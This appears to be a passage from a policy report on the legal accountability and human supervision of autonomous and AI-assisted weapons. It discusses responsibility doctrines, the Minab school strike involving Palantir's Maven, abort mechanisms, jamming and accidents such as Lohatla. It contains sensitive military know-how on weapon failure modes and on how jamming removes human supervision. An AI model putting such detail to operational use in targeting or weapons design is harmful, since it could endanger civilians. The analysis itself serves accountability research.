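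Repeated use complicates matters further. Suppose the munition has a 5 per cent chance of hitting a bus on each flight. On any one flight the commander is far from certain that civilians will die, but over sixty independent flights the chance of at least one such mistake is about 95 per cent (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). It is unclear whether a court should consider the single flight or the whole campaign. Gaeta suggests that someone who uses a weapon that has already hit unintended targets could have criminal intent. Spadaro similarly thinks that a first malfunction may not make anyone criminally liable, but that it puts the operator and her superiors on notice. Notice makes later strikes easier to prosecute, though knowing that a weapon has failed once falls far short of being virtually certain that it will fail today.

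Lawyers also disagree about how much the commander has to understand. Some think she needs technical knowledge of how the munition works, while others think she only needs to know what effects it will have in this attack. Bo and colleagues consider it unrealistic to expect everyone to know everything, and say that users may normally assume the developers and testers did their work in good faith. The earlier legal review of the weapon can therefore matter in a later trial. If the reviewers approved the munition only for roads without civilian traffic, and the manual said so, a commander who sent it to a road busy with civilian traffic would find it hard to deny that she knew the risk.

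Nobody commits a war crime in the accident, because nobody foresaw the harm. The commander would not commit one under either treaty even if she had not bothered to read the test results. Some countries punish certain war crimes committed through negligence, and others could discipline her or charge her under ordinary criminal law. Bo and colleagues observe that even negligence can be hard to prove with an autonomous weapon, because confusing displays and excessive trust in automation may have kept its users from noticing the danger.

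An operator with a camera and a radio link may be able to stop an unlawful attack, but the ICC may not be able to convict her if she fails to do so. Suppose that she sees the bus on her screen, has ten seconds to cancel the attack and does nothing. According to Bo and colleagues, it is unsettled whether failing to suspend an unlawful attack counts as committing the crime. The states that negotiated the Rome Statute could not agree on a general rule about omissions, so they left it out. Breaching the duty to take precautions is not in itself a war crime either, though it can help to prove that a commander meant to hit civilians.

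Engineers are even harder to hold responsible. They usually work in peacetime, and a war crime must be connected to an armed conflict. Gaeta concludes that in principle they cannot be responsible for war crimes when a weapon fails. She leaves open whether the law could turn the state's duty to review new weapons into a duty on the individuals involved. Marta Bo, who co-wrote the SIPRI study, has argued elsewhere that programmers can exercise considerable control over a weapon even after others start using it, and could be responsible if they foresaw the crime. Updating the software during a war would connect their work to the conflict. But the Rome Statute's rule on assistance applies only to people who help for the purpose of facilitating the crime, and hardly any engineer who built a poor classifier would have had that purpose.

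### Command responsibility

The commander who ordered the launch counts as one of the attackers. Command responsibility concerns someone above her, say a general who took no part in the attack. The general is guilty if three conditions hold:

1. The people who committed the crime were her subordinates and under her effective control, meaning that she had the material ability to prevent or punish their crimes.
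2. She knew about the crime or had reason to know about it. The wording varies, and for military commanders the Rome Statute says "should have known".
3. She failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish it.

The second condition appeals to lawyers who worry about a responsibility gap, because it lets courts convict a superior who should have known but did not. Some of them suggest treating the weapon itself as the subordinate. A commander who released a faulty munition would then be treated like one who failed to control a soldier who committed murder, and prosecutors would not need to prove that she meant to kill civilians.

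Spadaro thinks that each part of the doctrine is hard to apply to autonomous weapons. Her first objection is that the ICC's signs of a superior's effective control over subordinates make sense only for people. They include the power to promote, remove and discipline subordinates, and whether the subordinates share an ideology that the superior represents. Russell Buchan and Nicholas Tsagourias, who defend the analogy with subordinates, reply that commanders can also withdraw autonomous weapons, redirect them and confine them to an area. Spadaro answers that commanders can do the same with every weapon in an arsenal, including howitzers, which nobody considers subordinates. She cites a study in which staff of the Dutch Ministry of Defence attributed more agency to an autonomous weapon than to a drone with a human operator. This impression may explain the analogy's appeal, but it does not affect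 the weapon's legal status.

She also points out that a superior has to punish crimes or report them to the authorities. The general could do neither with a munition, however conscientious. The law defines effective control partly as the ability to punish, so it would be strange to infer that the general had effective control over the munition.

The most important practical objection is that a superior's guilt depends on someone else's crime, and a munition cannot commit a crime because it cannot intend anything. Buchan and Tsagourias argue that the forbidden act is enough. They draw an analogy with cases in which a superior remains responsible even though the subordinate has an excuse, such as diminished mental capacity. Spadaro finds the analogy weak because excuses are exceptional, whereas a machine never has a guilty mind. If the law stopped requiring a guilty mind for the underlying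 crime, a general could be guilty of a war crime because of an error that nobody could have foreseen.

The doctrine still applies to the people around the weapon. In the deliberate attack, a general who knew of the plan and let it go ahead is guilty. In the gamble, her guilt depends on whether the commander's recklessness was a crime. If the court follows the Yugoslavia tribunal, the general may be guilty because she should have known about the test results. If it requires virtual certainty, the commander and the operator have committed no crime, so the general can't be guilty under the doctrine either. A weapon that leaves its users less informed therefore also protects their superiors. This is why Spadaro would rather ensure that some human has enough control to be directly responsible than stretch the doctrine.

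Even so, the duty to prevent crimes requires superiors to act before anyone goes to court. Spadaro concludes from international case law that they should train operators to recognise malfunctions and shut the weapon down, limit where and when operators may use it, and obtain reports on its attacks. After the first bus was destroyed, the general might have to withdraw all munitions of that type until engineers had corrected the fault. If she did not, and an operator who knew of the fault used one in a way that amounted to a war crime, all three conditions could be met.

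### State responsibility

A state is responsible for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, set out these conditions in 2001. Under its articles, the conduct of a state's organs, including its armed forces, counts as conduct of the state. Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, explains that the general rules do not require proof that a person was guilty or that a particular physical act caused the harm.

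Boutin argues that state responsibility requires a causal link between something a human did and the breach. If an operator can override the weapon, she finds this link in the decisions of the politicians and officers who authorised it and set its limits. If nobody can intervene, she considers the link too weak, which makes attribution difficult. For these weapons, she proposes treating the weapon itself as acting under the state's direction and control.

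Gaeta thinks this creates a problem where there was none. If authorising a weapon is a sufficient link when an operator has a veto, it is hard to see why it would be insufficient when she has none. More fundamentally, the International Law Commission deliberately left causation out of its rules on attribution. A state can act only through people, so the law has to define whose acts count as the state's, and the test is whether they were performing a state function. A soldier who launches a munition is performing one, and whatever the munition then does is part of that attack. Gaeta warns that doubt about this would be dangerous, because states could blame software that nobody can explain.

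Her argument seems right for any weapon that soldiers activate. It also shows that an attack can be attributed to the state without a human being closely involved in the decision, whether or not the operator watches the weapon's flight.

For the state to be responsible, the attack must breach a rule as well as be attributable to the state. The deliberate attack plainly breaches one. The gamble very probably does too, because the commander used the munition knowing that it might hit buses and that there were buses on the road, and she had not taken all feasible precautions. The accident is a harder case because lawyers disagree about whether an honest and reasonable mistake breaches the rule of distinction.

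Pacholska illustrates the disagreement with an automatic gun that guards a military base. Villagers fleeing an attack approach the base at night, carrying machetes for protection, and ignore its warnings. The gun's software marks them as a threat. In one version, the commander asks human sentries to look. They confirm that the group seems hostile, and she authorises the gun to fire. In the other, the gun fires by itself. Pacholska thinks the first attack may breach no rule, provided no further checks were feasible. The second breaches the rules of distinction and precaution, because the commander could have had the target verified but did not.

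So human involvement can relieve a state of responsibility for the same deaths. This makes some sense, because sentries with a clear view might have saved the villagers. But it also gives armies a reason to add a human check for legal protection, even if the person checking can see very little. Whether the mistake was reasonable should depend on the quality of the check, and a sentry's approval should count for little if she had two seconds and a blurred image.

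Pacholska supports her view with a 2005 award by a claims commission for Eritrea and Ethiopia. The commission accepted that Eritrean shelling might have destroyed civilian property, but found no evidence of an intention to target civilians or of other unlawful conduct. She also cites a British court ruling and the positions of Israel, New Zealand and the United States. Opponents point out that Additional Protocol I includes the word "wilfully" in its definition of the crime of attacking civilians but not in its prohibition of such attacks, which suggests that a state can breach the prohibition by mistake. Gaeta agrees, so on her view the state is responsible for the accident too. She also doubts that a state could often escape responsibility by calling a software failure *force majeure*, the legal term for an irresistible or unforeseen event that excuses a breach.

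Pacholska agrees with Gaeta that existing law attributes the attack to the state through the commander. But she proposes a different rule for what she calls fully autonomous weapons, which are machine-learning systems that could change their own operating rules beyond the framework people had given them. No such weapons exist, but if a state used them, she would have the law treat them as agents of the state, much like its organs, so that their conduct would be directly attributable to it. This would not make the weapon a person or place any blame on it.

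Pacholska thinks that if such a weapon passed its legal review and malfunctioned in exactly the conditions in which testers had approved it, it would be unfair to make the commander face military justice so that the state can be held responsible. But if the commander did nothing wrong, a tribunal could already attribute the commander's decision to the state without punishing the commander, since attribution does not depend on guilt. The proposal would help mainly where the only identifiable breach was in what the weapon did. Describing weapons as agents also has the drawback of encouraging the idea that somebody other than the people who used them has acted.

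Victims may gain little from any of this. Claims commissions that can rule on a state's violations of IHL are very rare, and states often pay victims' families *ex gratia*, without admitting that they broke the law.

### War torts

In *War Torts* (2016), Crootof proposed making states liable for serious violations of IHL caused by autonomous weapons, even when nobody has committed a crime. She argued that convicting people who had neither intended nor recklessly risked a violation would undermine the moral legitimacy of criminal law. Domestic legal systems already impose similar liability. A factory owner whose boiler explodes may have to compensate the neighbours even if she took every care, because she chose to run something dangerous and profited from it. In a second article on war torts, published in 2022, Crootof extended the idea to civilian harm from lawful attacks with any weapon.

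The two versions would fill different gaps. The 2016 version would cover the gamble even if a court decides that recklessness is not a crime, but it would cover the accident only if an honest mistake can be a violation. The 2022 version would cover the accident either way. Both would provide compensation, but neither would supply a person to punish or blame.

The idea has precedents. Pacholska mentions special rules that make states liable for damage from their space objects and from hazardous activities that harm other countries. Having to pay for every destroyed bus would also give armies a financial reason to buy more reliable munitions, whereas criminal law gives them little incentive if nobody expects to be convicted. But a rich state might treat the payments as an ordinary cost of war. States would also have to accept the liability first, and it would be hard to persuade governments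 that prefer to pay without admitting anything.

### Finding out what happened

The gamble and the accident both end with a wrecked bus on a road. They differ in what people knew, so the legal outcome depends on the investigation. The Geneva Conventions and Additional Protocol I oblige states to search for people of any nationality suspected of grave breaches, the most serious violations, and to prosecute them or hand them over to another state. States must also suppress lesser violations. But Bo and colleagues found no universal guidelines on how to investigate, and states have wide discretion over what evidence they gather and how they assess it.

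Armies conduct several kinds of inquiry. Some are routine assessments of the results of every strike. A safety investigation looks for technical faults, an administrative one establishes the facts and can reveal organisational failures, and a criminal one gathers evidence against individuals. Bo and colleagues think that safety and administrative investigations will become more important with autonomous weapons, since many failures will result from small omissions by several people rather than a crime by one. A criminal investigation alone might clear the commander and the operator without discovering that the testing office had not sent them its report.

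For the bus, investigators would need at least the following records:

- The orders show who authorised the attack, what it was for and what limits the commander set.
- The settings show the target profile, the search area and the hours of operation. They would expose the deliberate attack almost at once, because the profile would describe a bus.
- The sensor data show what the munition detected and how confidently it matched the bus to the profile.
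- The software version allows engineers to test the same program that flew that day.
- The log of the operator's actions shows which warnings she saw, how long she had and what she did.

To tell whether the commander knowingly took a risk or the harm was an accident, investigators would need not only these records but also the test reports and the manual, which show what the commander had been told. Bo and colleagues add that investigators need a clear division of responsibilities, which autonomous weapons may blur by moving decisions to engineers and planners.

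A munition that explodes on its target destroys any data it carries, so the army loses the sensor data unless it receives them during the flight. A weapon designed to fly without a radio link, perhaps to avoid jamming, might leave no record of its last minutes.

Machine learning makes the surviving records harder to interpret. Investigators can see what went into the network and what came out, but often not how it got from one to the other. With the stored data and the same software, engineers could rerun the decision, altering the image step by step. They might find that the network mistakes wet, curved roofs for armour, without being able to say why. That could be enough for a court, which mainly has to decide whether the testers should have discovered the problem. If the weapon keeps learning in service, however, its software changes between missions, so the army would have to save a copy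 before every launch.

The United Kingdom told the UN talks in 2018 that automatic recording might even improve accountability, and the United States has made a similar argument. They have a point, because a soldier's memory of why he fired is unreliable and often self-serving, while a log of the target profile records exactly what somebody told the weapon to look for. Bo and colleagues report both this view and the opposite one, that complex code makes it harder to trace harm to anyone's intention. Which view is right for a given weapon depends largely on whether its buyers demanded good records. Bo and colleagues conclude that a weapon whose design prevented states from tracing conduct would probably be incompatible with IHL, but governments later deleted traceability from the UN text.

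International investigators generally need the attacking state's cooperation to see its records, and that state has an interest in the investigation's result. Bo and colleagues cite critics who say that armies' internal inquiries often lack recordings, trust military sources over civilian ones and treat each incident as a separate event. Gaeta fears that opaque software will add to the difficulty that military secrecy already causes.

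### The school in Minab

An American strike on a school in the Iranian town of Minab shows that much of this difficulty can remain even when people make the decisions. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Military staff used artificial intelligence to support targeting, but no autonomous weapon was involved. The system they used, Palantir's Maven Smart System, combines more than 150 kinds of data to help them choose targets and coordinate attacks.

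The school stood on land that had been part of a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images suggest that a wall separated it from the base by 2017, and an image from 2018 shows a football pitch and playground markings. Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation told reporters that the site still had its old military classification when staff entered it into Maven. One analyst had reportedly noticed the changes as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database.

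The officials described small failures that added up. The government wanted an overwhelming first strike, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Maven cut some of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes. The Pentagon had cut its teams for preventing civilian harm by about 90 per cent, leaving one person at Central Command, which ran the operation. No specialist in preventing civilian harm reviewed the school. Some staff also expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though the officials could not say why.

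Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence that its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts said that the government is primarily responsible for the quality of the data. Palantir has since added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target. This suggests that the software could have made a check that some staff wrongly thought it was already making, though adding the function is not an admission of fault.

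Maven was reportedly running Anthropic's model Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June 2026 that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. Even if a human made the final decision, a court would need to know who that was and what they had seen. In March, The Week's *Inquiry blames US for deadly strike on Iran school* (2026) reported that it was still unclear who had signed off on the target.

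If US forces launched the missiles, as a preliminary Pentagon inquiry found, the strike would be simple to attribute to the United States. The case for a breach is also strong. In September, a UN fact-finding mission concluded that the United States had not taken every feasible step to check whether it was attacking a military target, the Los Angeles Times reported. Honest mistake would be a weak defence because the mistake must also be reasonable, and publicly available images had shown a school for years.

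Individual guilt is much less certain. According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, the UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, and said that the failure to verify "went beyond negligence". That suggests recklessness, the state of mind lawyers disagree about. The mission's report is not binding, and a prosecutor would still have to show what a particular person foresaw. The analyst who noticed the changes did not plan the strike, and the planners may never have seen the note.

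The Pentagon holds the evidence that could settle this. A general from outside Central Command began a formal investigation in March, according to Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026). In July, President Trump said he did not think anybody would ever be able to say what happened. By September, officials said the investigation had been nearly complete for several months. In October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the Pentagon would not publish the findings before the elections of 3 November. Newsweek reported that it had still not published them by 26 November.

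## How can people prevent or stop a weapon's malfunction?

Japan also supports human involvement because somebody might then prevent or correct a weapon's errors, malfunctions and out-of-control behaviour before they cause harm. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a study for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Scharre (2016) counts all of these as failures because the weapon no longer behaves as its operator intends. By this definition, a weapon in working order fails if its program leads to the wrong attack in a situation nobody foresaw. Scharre thinks effective control requires people to predict the weapon's behaviour well enough to use it only where it will work, and to be able to correct it when they predicted wrongly.

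### How weapons go wrong

Parts break, and software contains errors. Scharre reports that rigorous testing has in some cases reduced software errors to between 0.1 and 0.5 per 1,000 lines of code. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines, so even at the lower rate about 2,000 errors would remain. Whether anyone notices a fault in time depends largely on whether it stops the machine or only misdirects it. When eight F-22 fighters crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific, all their onboard computers shut down, so the fault was obvious to the pilots. But a wrong digit in a stored coordinate might go unnoticed until the weapon hit the wrong place.

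A weapon can also misidentify an object even when every part works as designed. Scharre describes a study in which neural networks labelled images that looked like static or wavy lines as animals and other objects, with more than 99.6 per cent confidence. Anyone who saw the images would have noticed the mistake immediately, but an operator shown only the label and the confidence score would have had no reason to doubt it. To catch such an error, the operator has to see the sensor's image before the weapon strikes.

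An enemy may deliberately cause a failure by hacking the software, feeding the sensors false data or exploiting the weapon's predictable behavior. Such failures are probably the hardest to notice, since the enemy wants everything to look normal. Knowledge from outside the weapon can help people notice them. An officer who is given her own base's coordinates as a target will dismiss them as an error, as Scharre points out, but a weapon would attack unless somebody had programmed it to check.

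Operators notice a lost radio link at once because the picture freezes or disappears, but they can then no longer see or correct anything else that goes wrong. In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, a Ukrainian news report of September 2026, an expert gives the example of a drone that has to fly 200 kilometres by itself. If a system error occurs on the way, the drone could endanger friendly troops or civilians.

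Other failures arise from interactions between systems. On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones share index fell by nearly 10 per cent within minutes. American regulators concluded that an automated program had sold in 20 minutes what would normally have taken several hours to sell, and that high-frequency trading programs had reacted to it. Other researchers dispute this account, and prosecutors later charged a London trader with manipulating the market. But if the regulators were even partly right, someone supervising a single program might have seen nothing to correct. Exchanges now halt trading automatically when prices fall too fast, but Scharre observes that nobody can impose such a halt on two armies.

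A weapon that learns in service may go wrong gradually. Each attack can look plausible to the operator on duty, and people would notice the change only by comparing the weapon's behaviour with how it behaved months earlier. Japan therefore wants users to monitor capabilities that a system updates through self-learning. The best time for testers to look for changes is between missions, when they can repeat old tests and compare the results.

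### From noticing to stopping

To correct a malfunction during an attack, an operator has to notice that something is wrong, work out what it is, decide what to do and transmit an order. The order has to take effect before the point of no return, the moment after which nobody can abort the attack.

Scharre gives an example of a successful correction. On 17 April 1999, during the war over Kosovo, the crew of an American F-15E fired a missile at coordinates where they expected a mobile Serbian radar. A weapons officer in the aircraft was steering the missile using a camera in its nose. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture became clearer and the crew saw what looked like a church steeple. Three seconds before impact, the officer said he was ditching the missile and steered it into an empty field. The correction took about nine seconds, but the officer was already watching and steering,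 and he could tell from the steeple both that something was wrong and what it was.

Diagnosis usually takes longer in a complicated system. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station, alarms alerted the operators almost immediately. But they needed eight minutes to discover that a valve in the emergency cooling system was closed, and two hours and twenty minutes to discover that another valve was stuck open. A repair tag hid the indicator light for the closed valve, and the light for the open one had failed. The operators made some mistakes in the meantime, but Scharre does not blame them, since they could not have known better.

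An operator who suspects a malfunction can often stop the weapon first and investigate afterwards. This is sensible with a radar-hunting munition, because stopping it only means missing a chance to attack. It is much riskier with a gun that protects a ship from missiles, because a crew that switches it off during a raid may lose the ship. The crew must therefore work out within seconds whether the gun is really malfunctioning.

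Even a correct order to stop a weapon can come too late. In 2014, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group that campaigns on autonomous weapons, proposed that people should always be able to suspend or abort an attack quickly. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, object that this would outlaw whole classes of accepted weapons, because people have almost never been able to recall a projectile after launching it. They think a trained operator who understands a weapon's limits can control it even if she cannot call it back.

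Their objection is convincing for a stone or a shell, which lands before much can change. It is weaker for the Harpy, which according to Scharre can stay in the air for more than two and a half hours. In that time the enemy may withdraw or surrender, and friendly forces with their own radars may move into the area. An abort command becomes more useful the longer a weapon flies after the last human decision.

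### How many attacks happen before the stop?

The numbers in this example are invented. A weapon that can attack every 20 seconds develops a fault that makes it attack the wrong objects. Its operator needs 60 seconds to notice, 15 to decide what to do and 5 to make the stop effective. Counting from the first wrong attack, the weapon can make four, at 0, 20, 40 and 60 seconds, before the stop takes effect at 80 seconds and prevents a fifth. If the commander had authorised only two attacks, the weapon would have stopped after the one at 20 seconds, even if nobody had noticed the fault.

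| Arrangement | Possible wrong attacks (seconds) | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision without a limit | 0, 20, 40, 60 | 4 |
| The same, but the stop order works instantly | 0, 20, 40, 60 | 4 |
| The same, but the operator notices in 30 seconds | 0, 20, 40 | 3 |
| Supervision without a limit, link jammed, ten munitions on board | Every 20 seconds from 0 to 180 | 10 |
| Limit of two attacks | 0, 20 | 2 |
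| Limit of two, which the operator renews once at second 30 | 0, 20, 40, 60 | 4 |

A faster radio link would not prevent any of the wrong attacks here, because most of the delay comes before the operator sends the order. To match the limit of two attacks, she would have to notice the fault within 20 seconds, and how quickly people notice depends on their attention and how much they trust the machine. Supervision works better when attacks are further apart. If this weapon attacked every two minutes, the operator could stop it after one wrong attack.

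A limit set in advance still works when the operator is distracted or the link is down, but it stops correct attacks as well as wrong ones. A gun that had to wait for permission after every two shots would be useless against a salvo of ten missiles. When the limit runs out, the pause helps only if the operator uses it to check what the weapon has just hit. If she renews the limit at second 30, before she has noticed the fault, the maximum goes back up to four.

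### Ways to stop a weapon, and how they fail

The operator sends an abort command by radio, so it fails if the link is down. An enemy who learned to imitate the command could switch off every weapon in the air, so designers have to make the weapon check where the command comes from. That check may reject a genuine command.

An onboard abort works without a communications link. The weapon's software cancels the attack if a condition that people set beforehand no longer holds, for example if the object looks less like the target profile as the weapon gets closer. This doesn't help if the check relies on the same sensor or neural network that made the original mistake. If the network wrongly identifies an object as a tank with 99.6 per cent confidence, a check based on that confidence won't cancel the attack.

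A separate check is better if it works. On 24 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery misidentified a British Tornado jet as a missile and shot it down, killing the crew. A system that lets friendly aircraft identify themselves electronically should have prevented this, but it performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. The operator, who had to approve the shot, also accepted the wrong identification. Scharre prefers the arrangement in C-RAM, an American system that shoots down rockets and mortar rounds over military bases. Its software blocks fire near friendly aircraft, and a person then verifies each target.

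Japan names three more mechanisms, all familiar from landmines, as means of limiting how long, where and on what scale a weapon operates:

- Self-destruction means that the munition blows itself up, for instance after a set time. If the charge fails, a live munition is left lying on the ground, and if it works in the wrong place, the explosion can itself kill people.
- Self-neutralisation makes the munition unable to explode, for instance by disarming the fuse. The munition still falls on whatever is below, and whoever finds it can't tell from the outside whether the mechanism worked.
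- Self-deactivation happens when a component that the munition needs, such as a battery, runs out. It requires no order and hardly any extra parts, but it does nothing about wrong attacks while the battery lasts.

Timers and boundaries depend on other equipment. A munition designed to destroy itself when it leaves its search area needs an accurate position, which an enemy may deny it by jamming or falsifying satellite navigation signals.

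A safety device can also contribute to an accident. At Three Mile Island, a valve meant to relieve dangerous pressure stuck open and let a third of the water escape from the reactor core. After the Patriot battery shot down the Tornado, crews kept their systems on standby so that they could not fire automatically. On 2 April, a battery falsely reported an incoming ballistic missile, probably because of interference from other equipment. The safeguard then depended on the operator, who had to decide under pressure whether to end standby. The operator switched the battery to ready, apparently without realising or remembering that it was also set to fire automatically. It launched a missile that killed the pilot of an American F/A-18.

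### Why jamming removes supervision

Armed forces most want autonomy where they cannot rely on radio links, which is also where an operator is least able to stop a weapon. The incentive is strong in Ukraine, where both sides jam the radio signals between drones and their operators. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. It reports that autonomous navigation raised the success rate of drone strikes from about 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent, and that units often needed only one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. It adds that the strikes are not very precise and that the forces expect a hit within a "reasonable radius".

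The technology has since become common. In August 2026 the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN, citing Business Insider, described a function called target lock. A person picks a target and marks it for the drone's camera and guidance software, which then keeps the drone on course even if jamming cuts the video or command link. The Hornet, a medium-range strike drone, can lose contact even without jamming, because it communicates through a Starlink satellite terminal and a steep dive can turn its antenna away from the satellite.

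People still choose most targets. KSE Institute's *The Ukrainian Defense Technology Market* (2026) recommends guidance modules that keep drones effective under jamming, but describes the use of AI as still mainly human-in-the-loop. *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (Valle, 2026) reports that operators fly the drones by hand and neural networks steer the last stretch. Such a drone is not an autonomous weapon, but its operator can lose the power to abort when the link fails. If the F-15E crew over Kosovo had used target lock and lost the link fifteen seconds before impact, nobody would have seen the steeple and the missile would have stayed on course.

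A drone's control signal and its video feed can fail separately. Schwennesen, in *Eyewitness to war*, reports that interference with control signals has not disabled Ukraine's fleet of small drones, but that video remains an acute weakness for both sides. An operator who has lost only the video may still be able to send a stop command, but she has no way to tell when one is needed.

Designers have to choose in advance what a weapon will do when it loses contact. An enemy with a jammer can defeat a weapon that always aborts, or end human supervision of one that always continues. Target lock is a compromise in which the drone continues only towards an object that a person has already chosen. Whatever that person judged correctly about the target before losing contact usually remains true for the next few seconds.

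The expert quoted by UNN also describes drones that an operator guides to an area and that then search for and identify a target by themselves if they lose contact. According to UNIAN, Ukraine said that in its June 2025 attack on Russian air bases, some drones that lost their signal followed planned routes with the help of AI, and that their warheads activated automatically on detecting targets. Trench Art, a newsletter on the war, wrote in 2026 of drones that "autonomously hunt for Russian supply trucks" up to 100 miles from the front. This is hard to reconcile with a Ukrainian analyst's statement, also in the UNIAN report, that all deployed systems have a human in the loop to a significant degree. The newsletter and the analyst may have meant different drones or different parts of the flight. The longer a drone searches without contact, the more its users depend on limits they set before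 launch.

### The gun accident at Lohatla

Some malfunctions happen too fast for any operator to stop, even one standing next to the weapon. On 12 October 2007, an anti-aircraft gun killed nine South African soldiers and injured fifteen during an exercise at Lohatla in the Northern Cape. The gun wasn't operating as an autonomous weapon, although early reports called it computerised and suspected its software. Defence minister Lekota (2007) told parliament in *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka* that the eight guns in the exercise were set to manual mode, in which the crew aims at a target and clamps the barrel in position. In electric mode, the barrel moves freely within boundaries set by computer.

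The guns stood in a line, 20 metres apart, firing live ammunition at ground targets. The gun on the far right jammed, and technicians repaired it while the other guns kept firing. When the crew fired the repaired gun, it swung all the way to the left and hit the crews of the other guns.

Accounts of the burst differ. Mail & Guardian's *Female officer tried to stop deadly cannon* (2007), which relayed another newspaper's report the day after the accident, said that the gun fired hundreds of shells while an officer tried in vain to stop it. The published statement by Lekota, the minister, gives 15 to 20 shots in under a second. Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007), reporting the same speech, gives an eighth of a second for those shots, but a rate of at least 120 shots a second from one barrel is hardly credible. Engelbrecht's *Software acquitted* (2008)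 gives eight shells in two seconds. If either of Lekota's figures or Engelbrecht's is roughly right, nobody had time to notice the malfunction, decide what to do and act.

In January 2008, a military board of inquiry blamed a mechanical failure. According to *Lekota* (Semono, 2008), a connection between a selector lever and the gearbox that turns the gun had broken. Ten of the army's 48 guns of this type had sheared pins. A pin had also failed on a similar gun in another country, but the manufacturer had not told South Africa. The board recommended a redesign, and the army took the guns out of service until the inquiry was complete. Engelbrecht reports that the board and the police both ruled out software and human negligence.

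Richard Young, an engineer and the head of a defence company, disagreed about negligence. He told Engelbrecht that end-stops, which prevent a gun from turning beyond a set arc, were apparently missing. They would have blocked the swing and disconnected the gun's electrical and hydraulic systems. Shortly after the accident, Young had told ITWeb that he could not believe the cause was purely mechanical. He said he had seen a gun go out of control several times in trials in the mid-1990s, when it knocked down steel poles that engineers had put up to contain it. His evidence about the accident is second-hand, and the board had examined the gun. But his main criticism is compatible with the board's finding on the cause. Even if nobody's negligence caused the pin to break, people could still have died because somebody left out the end-stops.

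Outsiders could not easily settle the dispute because the full report remained secret. According to Politicsweb's *RELEASE LOHATLHA REPORT*, a later defence minister, Lindiwe Sisulu, confirmed that the report was complete, but an opposition member of parliament was still asking her to publish it and to explain why the safety pins that limit the gun's firing area had not kept the gun within that area.

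### One error, many attacks

The burst at Lohatla came from one gun. Scharre mainly worries that an autonomous weapon could repeat an error many times before anyone stopped it, and that identical weapons could repeat it at the same time. He uses the term "damage potential" for the harm a weapon can do before somebody corrects it. This depends on the weapon's explosive power, its surroundings, how fast it attacks, how much ammunition it carries, how far it can travel and how long a correction takes.

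To show the difference human approval makes, he imagines the same recognition error in several weapons that attack radars. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar its user has picked, so it will hit a wrong target only if one happens to be in its narrow field of view. The Harpy searches a wide area for hours and is more likely to come across a wrong target, but it can destroy only one. If a drone with several missiles had to ask for approval before each shot, people could stop it after the first mistake. Without that requirement, it could keep firing until it ran out of missiles, and a whole fleet with the same software might do the same.

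Scharre contrasts this with human error. People in the same situation come to different conclusions, so thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make exactly the same mistake. A commander who compared only average error rates would overlook this difference, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 100 soldiers each have a 1 per cent chance of attacking the wrong target, independently of one another, and that 100 weapons share a flaw that has a 1 per cent chance of making all of them do so. The expected number of wrong attacks is one in both cases, but the chance of ten or more is less than one in ten million with the soldiers and 1 per cent with the weapons.

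The argument depends on soldiers' errors being independent, but often they are not, because soldiers share maps, orders, training and databases. The outdated record of the school in Minab would have misled every planner who relied on it. Patriot crews all relied on the same software and unreliable identification system. The day after the Tornado was lost, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot responded by destroying the radar. Adding people who see only what the machine shows them therefore provides much less protection than Scharre's contrast suggests.

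People protect against repeated errors when they have information that the machine lacks. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American nuclear missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, thought that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles and reported a malfunction. He was right, as sunlight reflecting off clouds had caused the satellites' false alarm. An officer who had only the computer's report and no idea what a real attack would look like might well have passed it on.

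Machines are easier to correct than soldiers once somebody has found the error, because engineers can fix every copy with the same update, while an army may need months to retrain its soldiers. But this helps only with weapons that are still on the ground. South Africa's 48 guns shared a flaw, and the army could take them all out of service after one had killed nine people. If an army launched 48 munitions with a common flaw at the same time and had no means of recalling them, it would learn of the flaw too late to stop any of them.

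## How well do people supervise automated weapons in practice?

An operator with enough time and a working radio link can still fail to stop a weapon, because she first has to notice that something is wrong. Much of the public evidence on how well people do this comes from air defence, where crews have supervised highly automated weapons since the 1980s. This evidence is skewed towards failure, because shooting down the wrong aircraft leads to an inquiry, while a correct decision to hold fire usually leaves no public record.

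### Two Patriot shootdowns

The Patriot air-defence system has a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must approve each launch, and an automatic mode, in which the operator can only veto launches. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years of work on the system, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for defending against nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot works lower down, in crowded skies where it is much easier to mistake one object for another. The Army at first told units not to use the automatic mode, but came to rely on it after using it against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991.

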